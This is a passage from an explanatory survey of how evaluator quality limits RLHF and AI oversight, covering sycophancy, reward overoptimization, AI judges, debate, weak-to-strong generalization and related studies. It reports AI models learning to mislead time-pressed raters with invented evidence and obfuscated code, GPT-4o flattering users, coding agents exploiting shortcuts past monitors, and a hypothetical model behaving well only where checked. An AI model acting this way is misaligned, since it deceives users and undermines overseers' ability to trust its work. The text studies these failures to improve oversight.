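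Training can amplify even a modest preference. Leaving out ties, the preferred answer in hh-rlhf was the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.35 points in Bradley-Terry scores. If a reward model scored agreeable answers 0.35 points higher and the answers were otherwise equal, training with β at 0.25 would raise the share of agreeable answers from 50 percent to about 80 percent.

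Correct ratings could also contribute to this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing with users earns reward. The mistake is then in what the model infers from the ratings, so checking each rating individually would not reveal it.

### Persuading raters who are short of time

Raters can also make mistakes because they lack the time to check an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this worse. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students with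 Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three easy tests.

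| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters were also making an effort. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after the model's training than on those written before it. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the raters' own tests, though it had no access to them.

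When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model improved at the task, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages short during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward models could not have recognized it because they never saw the passage.

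Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which roughly a third of the prompts had also been cut short. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design because real evaluators often lack the full context.

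The question-answering experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is a reasonable illustration of what can happen when an evaluator rewards persuasive arguments without seeing the facts that decide a question. The programming result is stronger evidence because its reward resembled how the raters actually judged. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between the raters' own verdicts (0.63).

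Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that it has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

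OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes made at once, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

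A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point above a flattering one on the main signal and 3 points below it on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 20 percent of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 30 percent, the flattering answer leads by the same amount. With β at 0.25, a model that started with an even split would go from 69 percent candid answers to 31 percent. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

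User feedback is especially prone to this error. Sharma's crowd-workers were judging someone else's misconception, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up often holds the misconception and may have no way of knowing that the answer was wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could collect enough votes to average away nearly all the random error, but the preference for agreement would remain.

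The release tests missed the problem for a similar reason. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, side-by-side preferences and usage figures, so its results came from much the same judges who had supplied the new reward signal. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it and its researchers had discussed the risk.

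Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched anyway because the numbers were positive, and later wrote that the testers had noticed a "blind spot" in its other tests.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The failures in the release tests are better established, because there OpenAI was describing its own decisions.

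### What reward models absorb from the ratings

Most training on human preferences adds a second layer of error, because a reward model stands in for the raters. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied what a reward model learns by comparing an open-source model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf. An AI labeler marked each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score.

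Before training on the raters' verdicts, the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. Afterward it scored them 2.09 points higher, so it had learned much of what the dataset was meant to teach. Eloquence also raised the score, by 1.40 points before the training and by 0.81 after it.

After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26 percent of its training pairs. On 8 percent of all pairs, it had agreed before training and disagreed afterward.

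In some of these disagreements, the reward model may be right and the human label wrong. The separate AI labeler agreed with the human on only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human both before and after training, compared with 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model agreed throughout. A learner that averages out random errors should contradict some of its labels, because some of them are wrong. But the AI labeler may make the same mistakes as the reward model, and its labels were not always stable. The AI labeler also found no relevant difference between the two answers in 73 percent of pairs, so many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary.

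Revel and colleagues then had a language model change the tone of a sample of the answers while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. It was more likely to switch to the wrong answer when the rewrite made the preferred one sound less positive. The effect was small, and the study covered only one family of small reward models, but a change of tone should not have altered any of the model's verdicts.

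A reward model can also turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose only a few ratings cover answers with invented statistics, and most of those ratings are favorable by chance. New raters would probably correct the mistake, but a reward model fitted to the original ratings gives the same answer the same score every time, so its preference for invented statistics is stable enough for a policy to learn.

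### True reward and distance from the starting model

Training pushes a policy toward such mistakes, because the policy gets more reward for producing whatever the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting loss of quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and treated the gold model's scores as true quality.

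As the policy moved away from the starting model, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fits the gain in gold score:

gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d, and falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b). At that point d is e times its value at the peak, and the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen only to show its shape.

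| Distance d | Divergence d² | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Beyond a distance of 12.2, the policy would be worse than before training, even though its measured reward was higher than ever.

Random error alone would not produce this decline. If each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.5 points above the mean on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores 4.6 points above it. In both cases, half the gain is real quality and half is error. The score overstates the improvement, but quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must grow or start to favor bad answers as the policy produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training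 data.

In these experiments, the standard safeguard, a drift penalty, could keep a policy from diverging too far. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but it did not measurably improve the gold score there. Larger policies did not exploit the proxy noticeably more than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues' gold model was also a reward model, so they measured how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. Any errors the two share would not show up. In ordinary training, the raters' own mistakes add to the losses on these curves.

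Direct preference optimization and similar methods drop the separate reward model but do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for length, a known weakness of such training, did not prevent this rate from declining and may have made the decline worse.

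### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy for a reward model usually means the share of pairs it ranks correctly. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are, which training depends on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that true quality rises slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to most of what the starting policy writes. When the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers is low, no small change to the policy raises its reward much.

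A small example shows that an accurate reward model does not necessarily produce high reward variance. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a good one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.6 and gibberish worth 0. One reward model, the ranker, scores them 1, 0.98 and 0, which is the right order. Another, the separator, scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which places gibberish above the mediocre answer. The last column of the table uses the simplified learner from Sinha and colleagues, in which each answer's update is its probability times its advantage.

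| Starting policy | Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of reward | First gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% good, 79% mediocre, 1% gibberish | Ranker | 3 of 3 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 20% good, 79% mediocre, 1% gibberish | Separator | 2 of 3 | 0.160 | 0.065 |
| 1% good, 1% mediocre, 98% gibberish | Ranker | 3 of 3 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 1% good, 1% mediocre, 98% gibberish | Separator | 2 of 3 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

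For the first policy, the separator improves quality about eight times as fast as the ranker. It misjudges gibberish, which this policy hardly ever writes, but clearly separates the good and mediocre answers that make up nearly everything else. For the policy that mostly writes gibberish, the ranker improves quality about twice as fast as the separator. Razin and colleagues also prove in general that which reward model works best depends on the policy being trained. A benchmark that ranks reward models by accuracy alone, without reference to a policy, can therefore pick the wrong one.

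Their result concerns the speed of training, and a reward model that trains a policy quickly can still instill the wrong behavior. If its largest score differences favor flattering answers over blunt ones, for instance, the policy will learn to flatter just as quickly.

### The components of evaluator quality

"Evaluator quality" therefore has to mean more than how often an evaluator is right. At least four properties matter, and an evaluator can do well on one while failing another.

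Accuracy has to be measured separately for each important kind of case, because a rater who is 95 percent accurate overall may make scattered, harmless errors or may reward flattery whenever a user is mistaken. Accuracy on the worst category is often the most informative number, but it can be measured only if someone has defined that category.

Discrimination means giving clearly different scores to the current policy's answers when they differ in quality. It can fade during training. Once a policy stops writing gibberish, a reward model that mainly detects gibberish provides little further training signal.

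An evaluator has coverage if every difference that matters for alignment can affect its verdict. It lacks coverage if the rubric omits a criterion, if the reward model's input leaves out the relevant passage, or if none of the prompts contains a false belief. Someone has to notice the gap and fill it, as OpenAI did when it added tests for sycophancy after withdrawing the update.

An evaluator is robust under optimization if it stays accurate on the outputs of a policy that has trained on its verdicts. Accuracy measured before that training can be misleading. Wen's programming raters misjudged 31.3 percent of programs before the policy was trained and 45.7 percent afterward, although they were the same kind of people with the same time limit.

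Robustness is the hardest of the four to measure, because showing that an evaluator was fooled requires a better evaluator. Gao and colleagues used a gold model, and Wen and colleagues used answer keys from readers who had no time limit and an average of 34 tests per program. Where no better evaluator exists, developers can only measure robustness on questions with known answers and hope that the results hold for other questions.

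## AI judges and whether they raise the limit

A capable language model is the obvious candidate for a better evaluator. It can grade every output that training produces without skimming when there are many, and its pretraining covers more medicine and law than any one rater knows. Srivastava and Aggarwal report in their survey that AI feedback costs far less than human annotation and performs about as well. But an AI judge can raise the limit only if it recognizes good behavior that people would miss, and much of the basis for its judgments comes from people.

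### How constitutional AI works

Anthropic's researchers turned to AI feedback partly because the crowdworkers who rated their earlier assistant had rewarded evasion. That assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human ratings of harm with about ten written principles and a model that applied them.

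The researchers started with an assistant trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it complied with most requests. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful about its reply, and it answers that hacking the wifi invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They ask for a rewrite, and the new reply advises against the hacking. They repeated this cycle with principles drawn at random, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

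In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A language model is given a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, both replies and a principle, and picks the better reply. Bai and colleagues combined these AI judgments of harm with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and used the reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning.

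Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human ratings of harm. However, these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the ratings used to train the older assistants had rewarded evasion. The comparison shows that a written standard can replace thousands of harm ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the AI judge detected anything the crowdworkers could not.

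Bai and colleagues also tested AI judgment directly, on 438 pairs of replies. Researchers had chosen the better reply in each pair, and had written about half the pairs to be difficult, with subtle differences in harmlessness. Language models with up to 52 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences, especially when the language models reasoned step by step before answering. The trend suggested that larger models would catch up. Because the test scored models against the researchers' judgment, it could not show a model outperforming them.

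### Grading with a rubric

Current rubrics are much more detailed than ten principles. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team at Alibaba describes a judge for web pages written by coding models. Each of the 671 tasks has its own checklist, averaging about 26 items. More than a third of the items concern whether the page works, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge scores each page against its checklist, using the code and screenshots.

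The team found that good rubrics also made human evaluators agree more, partly because without them, evaluators tended to favor pages that looked impressive but didn't work. The team then compared two judge models' verdicts with human verdicts on pages from eight coding models.

| Judge | Correlation with the human ranking of the eight models | Agreement with people on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
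| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34–36% |

Both judges ranked the models much as people did, yet they disagreed with people on most individual comparisons. A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, so scattered disagreements cancel out. The treatment of ties may explain part of the low agreement, and with only eight models, the gap between the two correlations amounts to a few swapped places. Still, a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may be a poor source of reward, because reinforcement learning uses the individual scores.

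Training also exposed a flaw in judges that saw only code and screenshots. Models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and scripts. To fix this, the team used a judge that plans a series of clicks and other actions, has a program carry them out in a live browser, and grades recordings of what happened. Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code did not keep growing. The main change was in the judge's evidence, since it could see a button fail instead of having to infer the failure from the code.

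### Where the judge's standard comes from

An AI judge draws on written instructions, human labels and its own pretraining, and each can supply what the others lack. Suppose the judge is instructed to choose the more truthful answer about flu, but the instruction does not mention antibiotics. The judge has to rely on what it learned about antibiotics in pretraining, and so can correct a rater's mistake about them without anyone writing the correction into a rubric.

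Pretraining also influences how the judge interprets its instructions. For example, "Choose the less harmful reply" does not specify whether bluntly contradicting an anxious user counts as harm. Two judges given the same principle could disagree about this, and a developer would not see why from reading the principle.

Constitutional AI still uses human labels. The model that wrote the critiques had learned helpfulness from human ratings, and the final reward model was trained partly on such ratings. If those raters favored agreement with the user, the trained model could learn that preference even if the principles about harm were perfect.

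Written principles make the intended standard easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* argues that they are easier to understand and adjust than human feedback, which determines a model's values only implicitly. A reader can easily see that a list of ten principles omits honesty, but can't read tens of thousands of preference labels and summarize what they reward.

Bai and colleagues set two conditions for using AI to supervise more capable systems. The supervisor's abilities must grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and the supervisor must stay aligned with its developers' goals. The second condition assumes that much of the problem the supervisor is meant to help solve has already been solved.

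### Why judging can be easier than producing

One way around this is to keep a person as the judge and use AI only to help. The case for this rests on the claim in Leike (2023), *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that "evaluation is easier" than generation. Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer would miss many subtle bugs, but if another model points to a line and an input that makes it fail, she can quickly check whether it does. He thinks the principle holds widely, since spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they couldn't build.

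Leike himself named some exceptions, where producing something is easier than evaluating it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A member of the audience answered with digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Which task is easier therefore depends on what the judge can use to check the work. The question for alignment is whether the work people want from AI is easier to check than to produce, as a digital signature is.

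Leike's plan extends the principle in levels. People can reliably judge level-one tasks unaided, so they can train an assistant on them. They can reliably judge level-two tasks only with that assistant's help. A model trained on level-two tasks then helps them judge level three, and so on. Each step depends on people knowing when to trust the assistant. Leike worried that a model might be better than its trainers at identifying which level a task belongs to, and behave well only on tasks it predicted they could check. Proving that a bug exists may also require a complicated test case, which then needs checking too.

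Leike expects human institutions to do this worse as the levels rise, and gave the example of economic policy, where people may have no good way to tell which proposals work. He still believes that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce. Otherwise, he argued, anyone who found a good idea would struggle to convince colleagues, who would have to rediscover it for themselves. That argument is reasonable for ideas people can eventually follow, but it doesn't rule out proposals with flaws that no reader would find, an objection he raised himself.

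Another form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. A physics outsider in Leike's audience said he often cannot follow claims about quantum gravity, but learns more if he can get two physicists to argue with each other. Computer science has a more precise precedent. A limited verifier who can ask a powerful but untrustworthy prover follow-up questions can check claims far beyond what the verifier could work out alone, such as whether White has a winning strategy in a suitably defined version of chess. The proof translates the claim into statements about polynomials, where a lie forces the prover into larger lies that are easier to catch. The participant who raised this example had looked for an equivalent for ordinary arguments and had not found one.

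### Whether assistance adds information

If people reward the assistant for critiques they find convincing, the original problem may come back. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan described how people could train a model to write critiques that merely sound good to them, use it to help train a better critic, and end up with a system that excels at finding whatever looks like a problem to people. More rounds of training would not reveal the error, because every round would use the same standard.

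Whether this happens depends on how the person checks a critique. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 30 percent of the bugs in a program. A critic correctly names 80 percent of them, and she confirms 95 percent of those by running the program on the input the critic suggests. For the bugs the critic misses, she is back to 30 percent. In total she catches

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

or 82 percent. The critic has added information even if people trained it, because the program's failure does not depend on what the reviewer believed beforehand.

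Suppose she cannot run the program and accepts whichever critique sounds expert. A real bug and an invented one may earn the critic the same reward, so training does not favor the real one. If invented bugs are easier to explain, training favors them. Similarly, a critic that points out that antibiotics only work against bacteria helps the rater who believes they cure flu if she looks the claim up, but not if she rejects it because it contradicts her belief.

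An AI judge adds information beyond its human labels when it draws on knowledge from pretraining or supplies evidence that someone can check independently. Like any reward model, it can also average out raters' random errors. But if raters share a mistake and the judge learns its standard only from their approval, AI assistance spreads that mistake with less human labor.

Leike told Filan that this was a real concern and that researchers should measure it. They could, for instance, train a deceptive model and see whether assisted reviewers catch it. His preferred method, which he had described in the talk, is to plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and show reviewers one of the two versions at random. In an early trial with summaries, people who saw AI-written critiques found more flaws, although Leike called the effect subtle. One audience member objected that reviewers or assistants might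 detect signs of editing rather than the flaw.

The method can also test whether a critic's written critiques omit flaws it can detect. Researchers train a model to tell original answers from ones with a planted flaw, then count how often its critiques mention that flaw. If it distinguishes the versions 90 percent of the time but mentions the flaw only 60 percent, its critiques omit some information it could have given the reviewer. Leike calls this difference the discriminator-critique gap. Filan pointed out that the discriminator, too, might learn what merely seems flawed to people. Leike replied that people can verify why the altered version is worse, but conceded that this falls short of ground truth.

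Testing AI assistance on non-experts and having experts check the results also has limits. When OpenAI asked people who could not code to find problems in code with AI help, the participants did not know what questions to ask. Experts can also be wrong, and they disagree on the tasks Leike cares about most, including alignment research.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

An AI judge can have blind spots that people lack. This matters most when the judge and the model it grades have the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

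similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also takes account of the models' confidence and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

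When two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. With an error similarity of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 percent, so a second judge as accurate as the first lets through more than five times as many errors as it would if the errors were independent.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between score and similarity still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.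 Using a judge from another company does not necessarily remove this bias.

In a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. If the trend continues, AI judges will offer less independent error correction just as people come to depend on them more.

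Differences between models also help in training. When a model learned from a smaller model's labels, it improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

These are correlations on questions with definite answers, and the models predate the current generation. Goel and colleagues could not make two models less alike without also changing their abilities, so they could not show that similarity itself causes the bias. But it plausibly does, because if a judge and a model have both learned the same false answer, the model is more likely to give it and the judge will mark it correct.

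### What reinforcement learning needs from a judge

Even a judge without such biases may give a poor training signal. According to *The Verification Horizon*, reinforcement learning needs a judge that ranks outputs consistently and gives scores that separate good outputs from bad ones. A strict judge can fail to separate better outputs from worse ones. If it gives 2 out of 10 to each of four defective programs, it may be right that none is acceptable, but the equal scores don't steer training toward the program closest to working, and learning stalls.

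Filtering examples for fine-tuning requires different strengths from picking the best attempt. A filter mainly needs to keep bad examples out, and it can discard some good ones if there are plenty. The Qwen team tested AI evaluators on 104 tasks that required building a whole software project, and checked their judgments against the original projects' test suites. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of up to four attempts 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet the attempts that passed DeepSeek's filter had slightly higher average test scores, 0.611 compared with 0.595.

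The evaluators made mistakes that a human supervisor would recognize. Some approved plausible code without running it. Others repaired the code before grading it, or excused a failed test because the program's behavior seemed acceptable. Revising the instructions several times to address these faults raised the rate at which one evaluator picked the best attempt from 57.9 to 67.4 percent. Adding more rules then lowered it to 59.6 percent, which suggests that a rubric can become too long for the judge to apply.

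The Qwen team concludes that verifying complex code has become harder than generating it. This conclusion and Leike's apparently opposite claim concern different tasks. Leike's reviewer checks a specific bug that someone has pointed out, while the Qwen team wants assurance that a whole project does what its user intended, including things the user never specified. Checking suspected faults cannot provide that assurance, however many are checked, even though confirming one is enough to show that a program is flawed.

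One approach is to keep improving the judge as the model improves. In an experiment with coding agents, a monitor reviewed the agents' actions and penalized shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. Periodically, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts, and the team added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The share of tasks that agents passed while using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, and the share they passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. Both shares depend on what the monitor detected, so a task passed with a shortcut it missed would count as passed without one.

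### Training an opponent to find errors

Finding a judge's mistakes early is better than waiting for a model to exploit them. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train models to search for pairs of replies where people would clearly prefer one but a preference model favors the other. People can then label those pairs, and developers can add them to the training data.

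People cannot judge every pair, so the search uses disagreement among several preference models as a sign of likely error. One language model, the Leader, writes a reply. Another, the Follower, sees it and writes an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible. The Leader learns to write replies that make this difficult, because if the Leader stayed fixed, the Follower might find only the weaknesses peculiar to one set of replies. Both models are penalized for drift, so the Follower's ideal behavior follows the same formula as in ordinary training with such a penalty, except that disagreement replaces reward.

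To see what the search can and cannot find, suppose 80 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, and three preference models estimate that share.

| Estimates that people prefer A | Average | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.127 | Wrong, and the search can find it |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.062 | Right, but the search may still flag it |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | Badly wrong, and the search misses it |

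In small experiments, the trained pair produced more comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict than the untrained models did, including on new prompts. Formenti and colleagues used a synthetic oracle in place of human preferences, so they have not yet shown that the method finds errors people would recognize. They also acknowledge that all the preference models may agree on a wrong answer. This is likely if all of them learned from raters who favor flattery. The search is better suited to finding cases where the ratings were too sparse than cases where the raters shared a mistake.

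### Hard tasks without clear answers

Progress has been slowest on tasks where neither a test suite nor a confident expert can determine the right answer. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", such as deciding which research direction is worth pursuing, even though his team at Anthropic focused its assisted oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team doesn't know why its methods failed to help. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so a judge does no better by thinking longer or reading more arguments. If that is right, the methods might still work on tasks where reasoning matters, but the team lacks the labels to test this.

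Leike is optimistic overall, partly because recent models behave better in automated audits, in which AI systems probe and grade another model. He expects that people will still be able to read and understand the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher. For fuzzy work, he suggests writing a rubric, optimizing against it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit. Models could also try many ideas, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones. Replication would catch lucky results. But refining a rubric still requires someone to notice when high-scoring research is bad.

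A reader's comment on the post connects this difficulty to shared errors. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, and a field that relied on copies of a few related models would lose much of that independence. The reader adds that tasks not labeled as fuzzy also require judgment. For example, a model writing code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd result to mention, and people could not practically double-check every such choice.

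## Generalization beyond the training signal

A model trained by a flawed judge might not share the judge's flaws, because it could infer the rule behind the judge's verdicts without learning the mistakes. Suppose raters reward corrections of nine common medical myths but believe a tenth. A model that knows some medicine from pretraining might learn from their verdicts to correct medical myths in general, including the tenth.

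### A strong student and a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models far more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the model being supervised.

They first fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which showed what it could do with a perfect teacher. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. The researchers measure it as

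performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy on test examples. If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the student 70 and the model with correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely matches its teacher recovers nothing.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

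| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
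| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further language-model training on the answers being compared: 10 to 20 points more |

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, which could not happen if teacher quality were a strict ceiling. But the gain was weakest on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers raters preferred. If a teacher were right on 60 percent of pairs and a model trained on correct labels were right on 75 percent, a student that recovered a tenth of the gap would be right on only 61.5 percent. Burns and colleagues could not explain why reward modeling went so much worse than the language benchmarks. They also did not train a policy against the resulting reward models, so the small gain might disappear under optimization.

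The students copied some mistakes. In many cases, their predictions matched the teacher's labels more often than those labels were correct, which could not happen if the students had simply learned the truth. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, even though they were trained to imitate the labels and had more capacity to do so. With the confidence term added, a few students matched the truth more often than they matched their training labels.

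More training can undo the benefit. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. With unlimited data, plain fitting should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modeling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that point requires correct labels, which a real supervisor lacks.

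Weak labels can also improve a student in ways that its answers don't show. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the correct labels on some of the language tasks. The probe was right 72 percent of the time on the original model and 78 percent after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82 percent. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, although training the probe still required correct labels.

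### Why a student can outdo its labels

A teacher model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input, so averaging over random mistakes, as in Angluin and Laird's theory, does not explain these results. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers another explanation, that copying a mistake can force the student to make mistakes elsewhere.

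One example is a very crude teacher that labels film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A positive review that praises a film's horrible villain is labeled negative, but many paraphrases of it contain "incredible" and are correctly labeled positive. A student that gives paraphrases the same label must therefore either correct the teacher's mistake or mislabel the paraphrases.

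For a student that always gives paraphrases the same label, their bound simplifies to

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate and c measures how thoroughly right and wrong labels mix among similar reviews. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large share of the correctly labeled reviews has neighbors among at least 0.8 times that share of the mislabeled ones. With α at 10 percent and the student disagreeing with 10 percent of the labels, the bound is 8 percent, so the student must beat the teacher. If c is only 0.5, the bound rises to 12.5 percent and guarantees no improvement.

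Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The table gives the worst of five runs, with a slightly tighter version of the bound.

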